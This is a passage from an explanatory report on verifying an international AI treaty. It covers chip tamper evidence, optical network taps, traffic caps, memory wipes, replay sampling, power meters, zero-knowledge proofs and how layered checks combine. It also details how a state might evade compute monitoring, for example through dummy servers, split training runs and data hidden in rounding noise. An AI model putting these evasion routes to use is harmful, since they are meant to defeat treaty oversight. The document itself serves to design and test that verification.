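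On these assumptions, chip protection alone might make cheating anywhere from 3% to ten times more expensive for a great power. Designers cannot know in advance where a chip will fall in that range, because it may have a flaw they have not found. Even losing nine in ten of the monitored chips would slow work on them only tenfold, and with 5% of the country's chips hidden, the overall cost factor would be about 7. Chip safeguards are more useful against companies and small states, and they can force a great power to tamper with hardware that inspectors may later examine.

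### Looking for signs of tampering

Tamper resistance makes a chip hard to alter, while tamper evidence makes an alteration visible later. Ansari argues that a treaty should aim for tamper evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it checks that states are not diverting nuclear material. A seal that a government could break in a minute can still be useful if the government cannot restore it before an inspector looks.

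Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspections of data centres start with documents. The owner provides an inventory, a rack plan and the shipping records before the visit. Inspectors then count the chips, check the serial numbers of a random sample, examine the labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. They also check the identity of the people showing them around.

A recent smuggling case shows why each of these checks matters. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If private smugglers could stage this for an inspector,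 a government could do it much better.

Video inspections would be cheaper but easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to return randomly selected chips at short notice. A dummy chip with the right label would not pass an examination in the verifier's laboratory. Baker and colleagues describe scanning a chip's layout and comparing it with the published design, though making that comparison reliable is an open research problem. A thorough examination can destroy the chip, so the treaty would also have to settle who pays for destroyed chips.

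Inspectors can find a large programme by examining surprisingly few chips. If the state has altered a fraction p of its chips and inspectors examine n at random, then

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If China had altered 100,000 of 2 million chips, or 5%, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they examined, they would need a sample of about 120. If China had altered only 1,000 chips, enough for a run just over the MIRI limit, inspectors would need a sample of about 6,000 even if they recognised every altered chip.

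One altered chip can expose a whole programme because it gives the verifier a reason to examine many more chips and to question everyone who had access to it. A state that alters 100,000 chips therefore has to make every alteration undetectable. For sampling to work, the verifier must choose the chips from its own list and give the state little time to swap them. It should also collect chips that the state reports as broken, because the state could otherwise declare its altered chips scrapped and keep them out of every sample.

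Physical inspection cannot reveal an attack that leaves no physical trace, such as one that exploits a software flaw. Some evidence will also be ambiguous, because a technician may damage a seal by accident or faulty equipment may cause a failed check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that treating every malfunction as cheating will make an agreement collapse. It recommends measuring the usual rate of false alarms before the system enters service and agreeing in advance on how to conduct each further stage of an investigation.

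### Why rivals may never trust the same chip

All these chip safeguards also require the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer. In domestic regulation, a cloud company could act as a trusted intermediary, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that in an international agreement there may be no one every party trusts. American inspectors would have little reason to believe the usage log of a chip made in China, and Chinese officials would have little reason to install an American monitoring chip next to their most valuable models.

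Publishing the design would show what the chip is supposed to do, but the factory might have made something else. Researchers have shown that a factory can make hidden changes that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the risks from design through manufacturing, finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection, and recommends combining several.

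The history of nuclear arms control is also discouraging. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Naci Cankaya, the MIRI researcher who wrote this working draft in June 2026, concludes that the field should give very low priority to developing AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust.

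Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about shared devices, given the precautions described earlier. Those precautions may well be enough for a simple sensor, but they are much less convincing for a leading AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors.

### Connecting the two sides with light

Cankaya's alternative is for each government to trust only its own electronics. The verifier installs equipment that it made itself, and the two sides exchange information through optical fibre. The only parts that both have to trust are simple optical ones with no computing ability. The process works as follows:

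- Every data link between a group of AI machines and the outside world passes through the verifier's equipment.
- That equipment turns the traffic into cryptographic commitments, the short strings described earlier, and sends only these to the verifier.
- A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host state an identical copy. The host computes the same strings from its own record of the traffic and checks that nothing else has left.
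- Later, the verifier chooses some of the strings at random. The host brings the data behind them to a sealed room on the site, where computers replay the work.

In its simplest form, a splitter is two strands of glass fused together, so light entering one comes out of both. It has no circuits where anyone could hide a function. Inspectors from either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory at short notice.

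The verifier could still use its equipment to smuggle out secrets by slightly varying the timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, the host state's own equipment converts each signal to electricity and sends it on as new light with its own timing. The host could change the message at this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's equipment for comparison.

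*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to random numbers. Network messages contain some values that should be unpredictable, and whoever chose them could use them to hide information. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the equipment combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

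The computers in the sealed room also check one another. Cankaya proposes at least three small groups of machines from different supply chains, one trusted by the host state, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No verdict leaves the room unless the groups agree. This protects both sides only if the machines do not all share a weakness.

In this design, the AI chips can remain completely untrusted. They need no secret keys or special circuits, so states could apply the design to chips they already own. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months, whereas designing and distributing new chips takes years.

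### Limits of the optical design

The design still needs guards. Cankaya and colleagues assume that all communication goes through the monitored links, and they leave the physical security of the rest of the site to others. Information could also leave by radio, through the power lines or on a disk that someone carries out. The working draft proposes that people or sensors continuously monitor who enters, what they touch, the cables to the monitoring equipment and the area around the site. It describes full protection against tampering by a highly capable state as unlikely in the near future, if ever.

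Information could also leak through the monitored links. AI outputs can vary slightly when a computer repeats the same calculation, and a cheat could hide information in those variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely prevent this, and recent work suggests that doing so is possible in many cases.

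Preventing a model from leaving a site does not by itself prevent its training. The equipment at the edge of the site does not directly show what the chips inside are doing, and the April paper concentrates on inference. To monitor training, the verifier would have to put a whole training cluster inside one perimeter or tap the much faster links between the machines. It is not yet known whether optical splitters can work reliably on those links. The design also cannot find undeclared sites, and if the host state expelled the inspectors, its chips would keep working at full speed.

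Many of the components already exist. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that fibre splitters are available in large numbers and that the German stock exchange uses comparable monitoring equipment. But nobody has demonstrated the complete system. According to the April paper, its design still needs empirical validation and testing by specialists trying to defeat it, and a small demonstration would probably cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

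That estimate comes from the designers, and no independent team has confirmed it. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people discussed a system meant to work without trusting either side's chips. They largely agreed on what a first version should include, and some were planning small demonstrations. The field was still tiny and short of skilled people and money, and China had essentially no research community working on treaty verification for AI. That is a serious gap because the system depends on Chinese engineers to build half of the equipment and try to break the other half.

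## How far can monitoring slow forbidden training in known data centres?

Suppose a verifier knows where a data centre is and how many chips it holds, and the treaty allows its owner to run existing models but not to train new ones. The verifier wants to slow forbidden training by a large factor, ideally near the thousandfold target discussed earlier, without slowing lawful inference much or learning the owner's secrets.

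The simplest test for training would be job size, since large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days. Scher and Thiergart think this is unlikely to work against a state, which is in effect a single customer and can split a large job into many small ones that look harmless. Other measures rely on differences between training and inference. Chips that train together exchange far more data than chips that answer requests. Training also builds up a result over weeks, whereas inference starts from the same finished model each time.

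### Limiting the traffic between racks

AI chips sit in racks, cabinets that hold roughly 70 to 100 chips joined by very fast links. In ordinary training, each rack works on its own batch of data, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and shares that update with the other racks before the next step. An update can be as large as the model, whereas racks doing inference mostly receive questions and send back text.

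Data centres usually have a back-end network for heavy traffic between racks and a front-end network for requests and answers. The verifier would have the owner remove the back-end network and would cap traffic on the front-end one. Removing the back-end network alone would achieve little, because by one rough estimate the front-end network can carry a quarter as much. Scher and colleagues also propose slow cables to confine chips to inference, but only for the training algorithms of 2025.

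If a model has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, a full update is one trillion bytes, which a rack sending 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to transmit. If each training step takes ten seconds of computing, sharing every update in full would make the run about 10,000 times slower.

However, some training methods communicate much less because each rack trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends a compressed summary of the changes. The developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, shared updates once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. The 2026 assessment of Plan A that proposed the thousandfold target applied these figures to a trillion-parameter model. Five minutes of computing would produce an update that takes about 50 minutes to send, so the cap would slow training only about tenfold.

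The tenfold figure is very uncertain at the scale of the largest models. Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model, and a leading data centre would need thousands. Nobody has compared Covenant-72B with the same model trained in the ordinary way, so the method may have reduced its quality somewhat. A controlled test found no loss of quality, but it used only 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model. The slowdown could also be smaller than tenfold. If the racks could share updates every 300 steps instead of every 30, computing and sending would each take about 50 minutes, and the cap would at most double the length of the run.

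The slowdown also depends on where the verifier sets the cap, and published proposals differ more than a thousandfold. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 kilobytes a second. For comparison, Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month in late 2025 on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or about 20 kilobytes a second into each rack of 100. The Plan A assessment considers 10 megabytes a second. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the start-up Lucid Computing, recommends 125 megabytes a second so that racks can handle images as well as text. The last two columns of the table are illustrative arithmetic, and the slowdowns assume the Covenant-72B method with updates every 30 steps.

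| Cap per rack | Time to send one trillion bytes | Slowdown of a trillion-parameter run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | About 900 |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | About 10 |
| 125 megabytes a second | 2.2 hours | Little or none |

A strict cap would cause few problems if customers wanted only text, but it would rule out much video and probably AI systems that watch a computer screen or control a robot. Owners would also have to rewrite some inference software that now moves large temporary files between racks. They would reveal almost no secrets, because the verifier needs only to measure how much data passes, without reading it.

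### Models too big for one rack

Lucid Computing estimates at least a 350-fold slowdown, even though its cap is the loosest of the three, because it considers a much larger model. That model has 60 trillion parameters, which Lucid takes to be ten times the size of the largest current models. Training it would fill the fast memory of 36 to 71 racks, and those racks would have to exchange intermediate results for every piece of text the model trained on, in addition to occasional updates.

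The design also includes a router that sends each incoming request to a random rack. An intermediate result meant for a particular rack would usually arrive at the wrong one, so the cheater would have to keep resending it.

The estimate of 350 rests on assumptions that favour the cheat, and the central estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000. But all these figures come from an AI-generated appendix, and nobody had built the design or tried to defeat it when Lucid Computing published it. According to the appendix, the slowdown could fall to about 25 if the owner can choose which racks sit behind which router. Auditors would therefore have to assign the racks at random and reshuffle them regularly.

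This design would affect lawful users more than a simple cap would. Racks could only answer requests, so when an AI agent needed to search the web or run a program, a machine outside the rack would have to do it and send back the result. Because successive requests go to different racks, each request would have to include the whole conversation so far. Lucid Computing expects these restrictions to be fairly easy to handle for ordinary text generation but disruptive for researchers who experiment directly on the chips.

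The larger gap is that the design does not cover models small enough to train inside one rack. By Lucid Computing's figures, a modern rack can perform about 2.9 × 10^17 training operations a second at low numerical precision. At that rate, it would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 40 days without sending any data to another rack. Traffic caps may hold back models larger than today's largest, but they cannot stop a run just over the draft's limit.

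### Wiping the memory

A 40-day training run inside one rack works only if the rack can keep the partly trained model in memory. If the verifier could make the owner erase every rack once a day and reload only an approved model, the owner would lose any forbidden training progress that had not already been sent out of the rack.

The engineering firm Amodo Design is developing a way to prove that a wipe took place on hardware the verifier does not trust:

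- The verifier sends the rack a short random number.
- The rack uses it to calculate a huge set of further numbers, which overwrite everything in its memory.
- The verifier asks for the numbers stored at randomly chosen places and allows too little time for the rack to recalculate them or fetch them from another machine.
- The owner reloads the approved model through a fast connection.

The procedure exposes almost no secrets, because only meaningless numbers leave the rack, but it is slow. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that it would take about 24 hours on a current Nvidia system. The firm got this figure by filling a single one-terabyte drive, which took an hour and 35 minutes and slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes, and scaling the result up to 15 terabytes. It ran the complete procedure only on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

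Amodo Design estimates about 43 minutes for one tray of a rack, excluding the disks, based on how quickly an H200 server could generate the numbers. This figure corrects the firm's first calculation, which left out part of the security requirement.

The wipe would also leave some memory intact. The Plan A assessment infers from Amodo Design's inventory that about 110 terabytes per rack would remain, enough to hold about a hundred models of one terabyte each. Most of this is spare capacity inside the disks, which an owner could reach by rewriting the disks' control software. Keeping all disks outside the racks would solve this problem and remove most of the delay. Amodo Design thinks it could then reduce the unwiped memory to less than one gigabyte, though it still has to work out how to include the chips' own control software in a system that small.

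At 43 minutes per wipe, a daily wipe would take up 3% of each rack's time, and a wipe every eight hours would take up 9%. Hourly wipes would take up 72%, which no commercial operator would accept.

A daily wipe is useful only alongside a strict traffic cap. Lucid Computing calculates that training a model with 100 billion parameters requires about 0.8 terabytes of working data. Under a cap of 125 megabytes a second, the owner could copy all of it out of the rack in under two hours, wait for the wipe, and copy it back. Each copy would take 22 hours at 10 megabytes a second and three months at 100 kilobytes a second.

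### Replaying a random sample

Traffic caps and wipes limit what the chips can do. In replay, a separate machine checks the chips' past work by repeating a random sample of the computations, using records from the verifier-owned equipment described earlier.

A small sample can support a strong conclusion, as it did in the search for altered chips. If a fraction p of the outputs are false, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when

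p = 3/n

After n clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of the outputs are false, whatever the size of the data centre. The limit is 1% after 300 clean checks and 0.01% after 30,000. The rule requires the verifier to choose its sample after the host state has committed to the record, and it assumes that replaying a false output always exposes it.

The number of false outputs matters as well as their share, since 1% of a billion is ten million. The Plan A assessment assumes that the replay machine has 1% of the site's computing power and is a tenth as efficient, because it has to run software written for different chips. It could then check one computation in 1,000, so a cheat could expect to get about 1,000 false ones through before being caught. These would achieve little as long as the treaty limits the size of each one.

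In replay, taking samples is easier than removing the small variations between repeated calculations mentioned earlier. These arise because chips round numbers differently depending on how they divide up the work. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the prototypes of the time could not distinguish about 1% of outputs from this noise. A cheat could hide data in that 1% however many samples the verifier took. On a link capped at 100 kilobytes a second, this would leave one kilobyte a second, or 86 megabytes a day, for smuggling.

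*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring this remaining space. The better a permitted computation predicts each piece of output, the less room is left for anything else. Removing the noise altogether would be better still. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inference can be replayed exactly, without changing the chips' low-level software, if the owner reports some extra information about how each calculation ran. The check then either passes or fails, and the owner can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

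This is a big improvement on a 1% error, but keeping a whole data centre exactly repeatable for years is much harder than a demonstration. A single unpredictable software component or a routine update can spoil the match. Some of the software comes from vendors who do not publish their code, so the data centre's owner could not fix it alone.

### Who has to trust the replay machine

The verifier has to be sure that the replay machine reports accurate results, and the host state has to be sure that the machine does not leak secrets. The verifier can trust the results if it builds the machine itself. But that machine would have access to the model's parameters, the inference code and some customers' conversations, so the designs described earlier put it in a sealed room.

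Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could reduce secret leaks from such a room to a few kilobits a second, for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. This protects large secrets much better than small ones. At one kilobit a second, a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years to steal, but about 11 megabytes would still leak each day, easily enough for a written account of a new training method.

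If the host state built the machine instead, the host has nothing to fear from it, but the verifier sees only commitments and cannot read the program. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* considers letting the host state's machine do the replay inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, as well as the reverse arrangement. The paper includes a plan for a prototype but no test results.

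Machines from both sides could also check each other, as in Cankaya's sealed room. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol for resolving a disagreement between two computers when at least one of them is honest. The protocol narrows down the disagreement step by step until it identifies the dishonest computer, and doubling the size of the model adds very few steps. If each government supplied one of the machines, the verifier could settle a dispute without repeating an entire computation.

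### Telling training from inference

Even perfect replay shows only that the chips ran the program their owner declared, not whether that program was training a model. Cankaya and colleagues designed their monitoring equipment to provide raw evidence, and they leave others to judge whether it indicates training.

Even a verifier who can read a program may not be able to tell whether it trains a model, because the owner can disguise the code's purpose, and computer scientists have proved that no test can classify every possible program correctly. Plan A would avoid this problem by listing approved models and inference programs. The verifier would then only need to use replay to confirm that the chips used something on the list. But companies would have to register every model and every new version of their software before using it.

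*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test that works even if the verifier cannot read the program. The paper calls a workload compartmentalised if it splits into many separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of arithmetic. It argues that inference naturally has this property and that large training runs necessarily lack it.

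One co-author gives rough numbers for the difference. The owner first commits to a fixed package containing the model and its inference code. Anyone with that package can reproduce an answer from about 2 megabytes of input, even for a conversation of a million tokens. Training on a trillion tokens takes about a million times as much input and arithmetic. A cheat could try to split the training into small steps, but each step needs the partly trained model as input. For one of the largest current models, that is 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the 2-megabyte allowance.

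This measure could also catch smaller runs near the MIRI limit that traffic caps would miss, since training a model with 100 billion parameters needs 0.8 terabytes, 400,000 times the allowance. It is less clear how well it would work against small adjustments to an existing model, which can take up thousands of times less space than the model. The owner must also be unable to replace the fixed package often, because a host state that could register new parameters every day could train elsewhere and use the declared chips to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

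The paper's claim that no training method could get around the test is a theoretical argument. If the argument is right, the test would burden lawful users little and reveal few secrets, which makes it one of the more attractive proposals for outsiders to try to break.

### Accounting for the whole machine

Replay cannot reveal undeclared work, so the verifier also has to measure how much computing or memory the declared answers required and check how much of the machines' capacity that leaves for anything else.

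If declared work accounts for 95% of a data centre's capacity, at most 5% is left for secret training, which slows it by a factor of at least 20. Accounting for 99% raises that factor to 100, and reaching 1,000 would require 99.9%. The power readings mentioned earlier could leave 5.9% unexplained under favourable conditions, which would slow secret training by a factor of about 17.

Baker and colleagues point out another benefit, which is that fabricating convincing records takes computing power. If the verifier has accounted for the site's capacity, a cheat can use no more computing power to fake the records than the declared work would have taken.

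This method suits inference poorly because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. The owner would have to fill the rest with pointless calculations. According to the Plan A assessment, this padding probably could not bring total use to 99% without slowing inference severely, perhaps tenfold.

Memory may be easier to account for. The owner could fill all unused memory with random numbers and answer surprise questions about them, as in a wipe, while the approved model keeps running. A secret training run would then have nowhere to store its data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* called this promising but noted that nobody had demonstrated a robust version. The owner would disclose little beyond how busy the site is and how much memory its models use.

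### What a power meter can detect

A power meter is the least intrusive of these instruments, because the verifier can attach it to an incoming cable without touching the chips. In ordinary training, the chips all compute together and then all communicate, about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses this rhythm to detect training. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, taken only twice a second, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

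Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. It required between 93% (the figure mentioned earlier) and 267% extra computing, so evading the meter alone would make training roughly two to four times slower. All of the power readings were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

A developer can shape a chip's power use while training a model on it. In an informal experiment described in the Plan A assessment, an AI model was asked to write a training program whose power use would trace the outline of a reclining man. The resulting curve was recognisable, and the small network being trained did improve. The experiment used a single chip, and shaping the combined power use of thousands would be harder.

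Traffic caps could also make the meter less useful. The method detects chips that train in step. If a cap forces racks to train separately, their rhythms may fall out of sync and become hard to pick out in the reading for the whole site. Meters on individual racks would avoid this, but there would be more equipment to guard.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the host state keep its model secret without a sealed room or a trusted replay machine. It is a mathematical certificate that a committed program turned a given input into a given output. The verifier can check it without learning anything about what the host state wants to hide, such as the model's parameters.

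Producing these certificates takes a lot of computing. In small experiments, the Plan A assessment found that proving one token took over a million times as long as generating it. This may matter less than it seems, because the host state would have to prove only a random sample of tokens. If it set aside 0.1% of the site's computing for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. A cheat could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before being caught. The assessment at first equated this with a few gigabytes of smuggled data.

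The author later corrected this figure in the discussion below the assessment. Each false step can carry more than one token, because it also produces about 30 kilobytes of intermediate values that the model stores for later use. A billion false steps could therefore carry about 30 terabytes, enough for 30 complete models of a trillion bytes each. The author still considered this tolerable, but that seems hard to accept unless a traffic cap also limits how quickly the data can leave.

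Experts on these proofs raised another problem in the same discussion, and it is still unresolved. They said that a certificate for one token must also cover all the text before it, which could multiply the work of proving by another factor of 10,000 for a typical conversation. The host state could then prove only one token in ten trillion, or about 48 a month out of Google's 480 trillion. The author replied that the certificate wouldn't need to cover the earlier text if the host state had already committed to the stored values at every step. Participants also mentioned that faulty proof systems have accepted false statements.

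A faster version replaces the chip's actual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which made the proofs about ten times faster in the same experiments. But the simplified model's answers sometimes differ slightly from the real model's, and a cheat could use the differences to hide about 0.3 bits in each token, around a tenth of what the text itself can carry.

Research on these proofs is moving quickly. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove production inference in the chips' own number format while hiding the parameters, the number of layers and the deployed number format. An ordinary computer could check the result. The method is designed for customers who suspect that a company has substituted a cheaper model. It shows that the company holds a valid computation for each answer, but a treaty verifier would also need to know that the chips did nothing else.

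In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that similar proofs could cover training itself. They aim to keep the overhead below 10%, because no developer would accept a doubling. Earlier systems handled only inference or light adjustments to a model, and only for models of up to about 13 billion parameters. Proofs of training would be most useful for the approved training runs in the MIRI draft's middle tier.

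*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review from November 2026, is more cautious. It measures the overhead of proofs for inference, light adjustments and small-scale training, and finds that memory limits which jobs are feasible. It lists seven problems that researchers must still solve before such proofs become practical, including how to commit to data as it passes through the network. That problem is central to a treaty, because a proof about traffic is of little use if the verifier cannot be sure that the record of the traffic is complete.

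### How strict the measures would have to be

According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, meeting any one of three thresholds would probably make training impractical with current algorithms. The thresholds target the division of work described earlier, in which declared chips generate attempts for reinforcement learning and the hidden 5% train on those attempts.

| Measure | Threshold judged sufficient | Nearest result so far |
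|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computing | Over 95% | About 94%, from power readings in favourable conditions |
| Time between memory wipes | A few minutes | One wipe takes about 43 minutes, by estimate, without disks |
| Output that escapes replay | Below 0.01% | About 1% in early prototypes; exact replay for some inference |

The threshold for unexplained computing at a declared site is based on the share of chips that the state hides. Once less than 5% of the declared capacity is unexplained, the site gives the state little more computing power for forbidden training than its hidden chips already do.

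The reasoning about wipes assumes a traffic cap of 100 kilobytes a second. The state would keep sending newly trained models to the declared racks, but at that rate a small specialised model of 3 gigabytes would take over eight hours to arrive, and a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it finished. Only models of about 5 megabytes could get through in a minute, and the analysis found no example of anyone splitting a leading model into so many tiny parts without ruining it.

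The leakage threshold limits how many attempts could return to the hidden chips. Reinforcement learning can keep only the most informative attempts, but its results suffer even when it keeps one in 16. With leakage below 0.01%, it could keep only one in 10,000.

These thresholds are informed guesses that Joshua Clymer, who wrote the analysis, made after about a week of work. The first threshold also seems too generous. With 5% of chips hidden and 5% of the declared capacity unexplained, the earlier formula gives a cost factor of about 10, which would delay a government but not make training impractical.

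Of the three, the leakage threshold looks the most achievable. A verifier needs only 30,000 clean checks to reach 0.01%, and in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya expects his system to screen millions of computations a day. The remaining task is to make replay exact everywhere. Wiping every few minutes would need a method at least ten times faster than Amodo Design's estimate, and would still take up most of the machines' time unless each wipe lasted only seconds.

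Clymer wrote that nobody had built a prototype that met any of the thresholds. In a later note he was more optimistic. He expected that developers could produce some of these measures at short notice, and named replay and proofs about memory as probably workable.

Adversarial testing has begun on a small scale. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot replay system that the firm is building for a rack of H200 chips, and a testbed where Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. At the testbed, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Those results will be better evidence than any of the estimates above, but the paper doesn't include any yet.

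### New training algorithms

Traffic caps, wipes and limits on leakage all work because current training methods need more communication than inference does. Clymer sees no fundamental reason why this should remain true. Developers might learn to build a capable model from thousands of tiny specialised ones that can each be trained between wipes, or to compress updates until they are smaller than the data that produced them. Racks might also train on separate subjects for weeks at a time before combining their results.

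Instead of large runs, a state could also use its declared racks to train many small models as experiments, then use the findings to improve a run on its hidden chips. Only the findings would need to leave the data centre, and they could fit in a few pages of text. No cap on outgoing data could block that little text and still allow ordinary conversation.

Clymer estimates that working around the strict versions of these measures would take at least a year if people did the research, and possibly much less if advanced AI did it. He hopes governments could use that year to develop more robust security features inside the chips. But such chips are several years away on the estimates given earlier, so the first set of measures might have to last until then.

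Measures that check the work itself, such as replay against a list of approved models or a full account of the machine's memory, should stay effective longer than a traffic cap because they do not depend on how much data training needs to send. A cap is quicker to install but would need regular tightening. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of monitoring to become more expensive the longer AI advances before an agreement, and warn that it might eventually become impossible.

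## What do several imperfect measures add up to?

None of the measures described so far would stop a great power from cheating on its own, so every serious proposal combines several. Chances of detection accumulate, so several weak checks can amount to a strong one. The factors by which measures raise the cost of cheating can multiply, but only under certain conditions. When a government can choose between several ways of cheating, the treaty is only as strong as its protection against the easiest one.

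### Three rules for combining measures

Suppose six layers of verification each catch 30% of violations, so that each misses 70%. If the layers fail independently, all six miss the same violation with a probability of 0.7^6, or about 12%. Together they catch 88%. More generally, if the layers miss a violation with probabilities m₁, m₂ and so on, then

chance of detection = 1 − (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)

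*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule for computer security and notes that the rule needs correcting when the layers are not independent.

This rule helps the verifier most against a cheat who wants to stay hidden. As *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains, a government that wants to appear compliant has to get past every layer on every attempt. An ordinary hacker can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. The government also has to make monitoring devices produce false records that will survive later checks, because if it switched a device off, the verifier would notice that the records had stopped arriving.

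False alarms accumulate too. If each of six layers gives a false alarm at an honest site 1% of the time, at least one will do so about 6% of the time. If the verifier waited until two layers agreed before accusing anyone, false alarms would fall to about 0.15%, but the six layers would catch only 58% of real violations.

Cost factors multiply when each measure restricts something different that the same training run needs. Suppose searches leave a state with a tenth of the chips it wanted, and it has to scatter them so widely that each does a fifth of its normal work. The state can then do a fiftieth of the training it planned, which is a cost factor of 50. But two caps on the same traffic slow a run only as much as the stricter cap does, so if one would slow it tenfold and the other fivefold, together they slow it tenfold.

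A cheater can also rearrange the work so that factors that look separate no longer multiply, as in Clymer's example of a training run split between monitored and hidden chips.

The third rule applies when the state has a choice of routes. Suppose it could train secretly in declared data centres at 1,000 times the normal cost, tamper with declared chips at 1,000 times, or use a hidden stock of chips at 20 times. The treaty's cost factor is 20, the lowest of the three, and making the first two routes ten times harder would not change it. If the state used all three routes at once, their capacities would add up and the factor would fall to about 19.

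Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to detection. They distinguish four ways to cheat:

- declaring work that the chips did not do;
- declaring forbidden work truthfully and hoping that nobody notices;
- doing undeclared work at a declared site;
- using chips that the verifier does not know about.

If the verifier catches the first three 90% of the time and the last 40%, a sensible cheat will choose the last, and the treaty's real detection rate is 40%. Adding more measures raises that rate only if they cover the route the cheat takes.

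A state could also commit a violation on each route that is too small to notice. Baker and colleagues would allow for this by giving inspectors a stricter limit on each route than the treaty sets overall. Dividing the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations equally among the four routes would require inspectors to be able to detect 2.5 × 10^23 operations on each.

### When the layers fail together

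Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the comparison to argue for combining methods, because the strengths of one can cover the weaknesses of another. This works only if the protections don't all fail at the same time, a condition that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines. Under a treaty, a hostile state would deliberately search for a weakness that all the methods share, rather than wait for them to fail together by chance.

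Suppose there is a one in five chance that some common cause has disabled all six layers. In the other four cases out of five, the layers catch 88% of violations, which is about 71% overall. Doubling the number of layers to twelve would raise this only to 79%, and no number of extra layers could raise it above 80%. Halving the chance of the common cause would also raise it to 79%, so a verifier with six layers may gain as much by removing a shared weakness as by building six more.

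Nobody has measured how often treaty verification layers would fail together, but there is some evidence from software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five of them by majority vote gave less than half of the expected gain in reliability. Monitoring devices from separate suppliers could have a similar problem if engineers used similar AI tools to program them.

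Relying on the same supplier for several measures is an obvious weakness. If the network monitors, power sensors and replay computers all contained processors from one manufacturer, a single hidden function could corrupt all three. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends building each monitor from several very simple devices that come from different supply chains and check one another's results.

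A false chip inventory would be harder to notice, because location reports, licences, power meters and random samples all start from a list of existing chips. If a state keeps 10,000 chips off that list before the treaty begins, all of these measures can work perfectly and still miss them.

The inspectorate could be another shared weakness. If one agency installs the monitors, reads the meters and receives whistleblowers' reports, a state that recruits a few senior officials there may learn about every check in advance. Separate American and Chinese efforts, which the MIRI draft supports, would reduce this risk.

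Many methods also depend on the host state's consent. Of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues classify, five, such as satellite images and customs data, need little or no help from the suspected country. Three are kinds of inspection that need its permission, and the other two need international rules about chip design. Of the six layers proposed by Baker and colleagues, only national intelligence is meant to work fully without the host state's cooperation. Expelling the inspectors would therefore leave only that layer and, in the example above, a 30% chance of detection. Expulsion would itself raise suspicion, so a government that wanted to remain in the treaty would more likely delay visits and restrict access gradually.

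New research can also weaken several measures at once. Low-communication training methods threaten traffic caps in declared data centres, a problem that MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* also raises. The same methods make it practical to train across many small undeclared sites.

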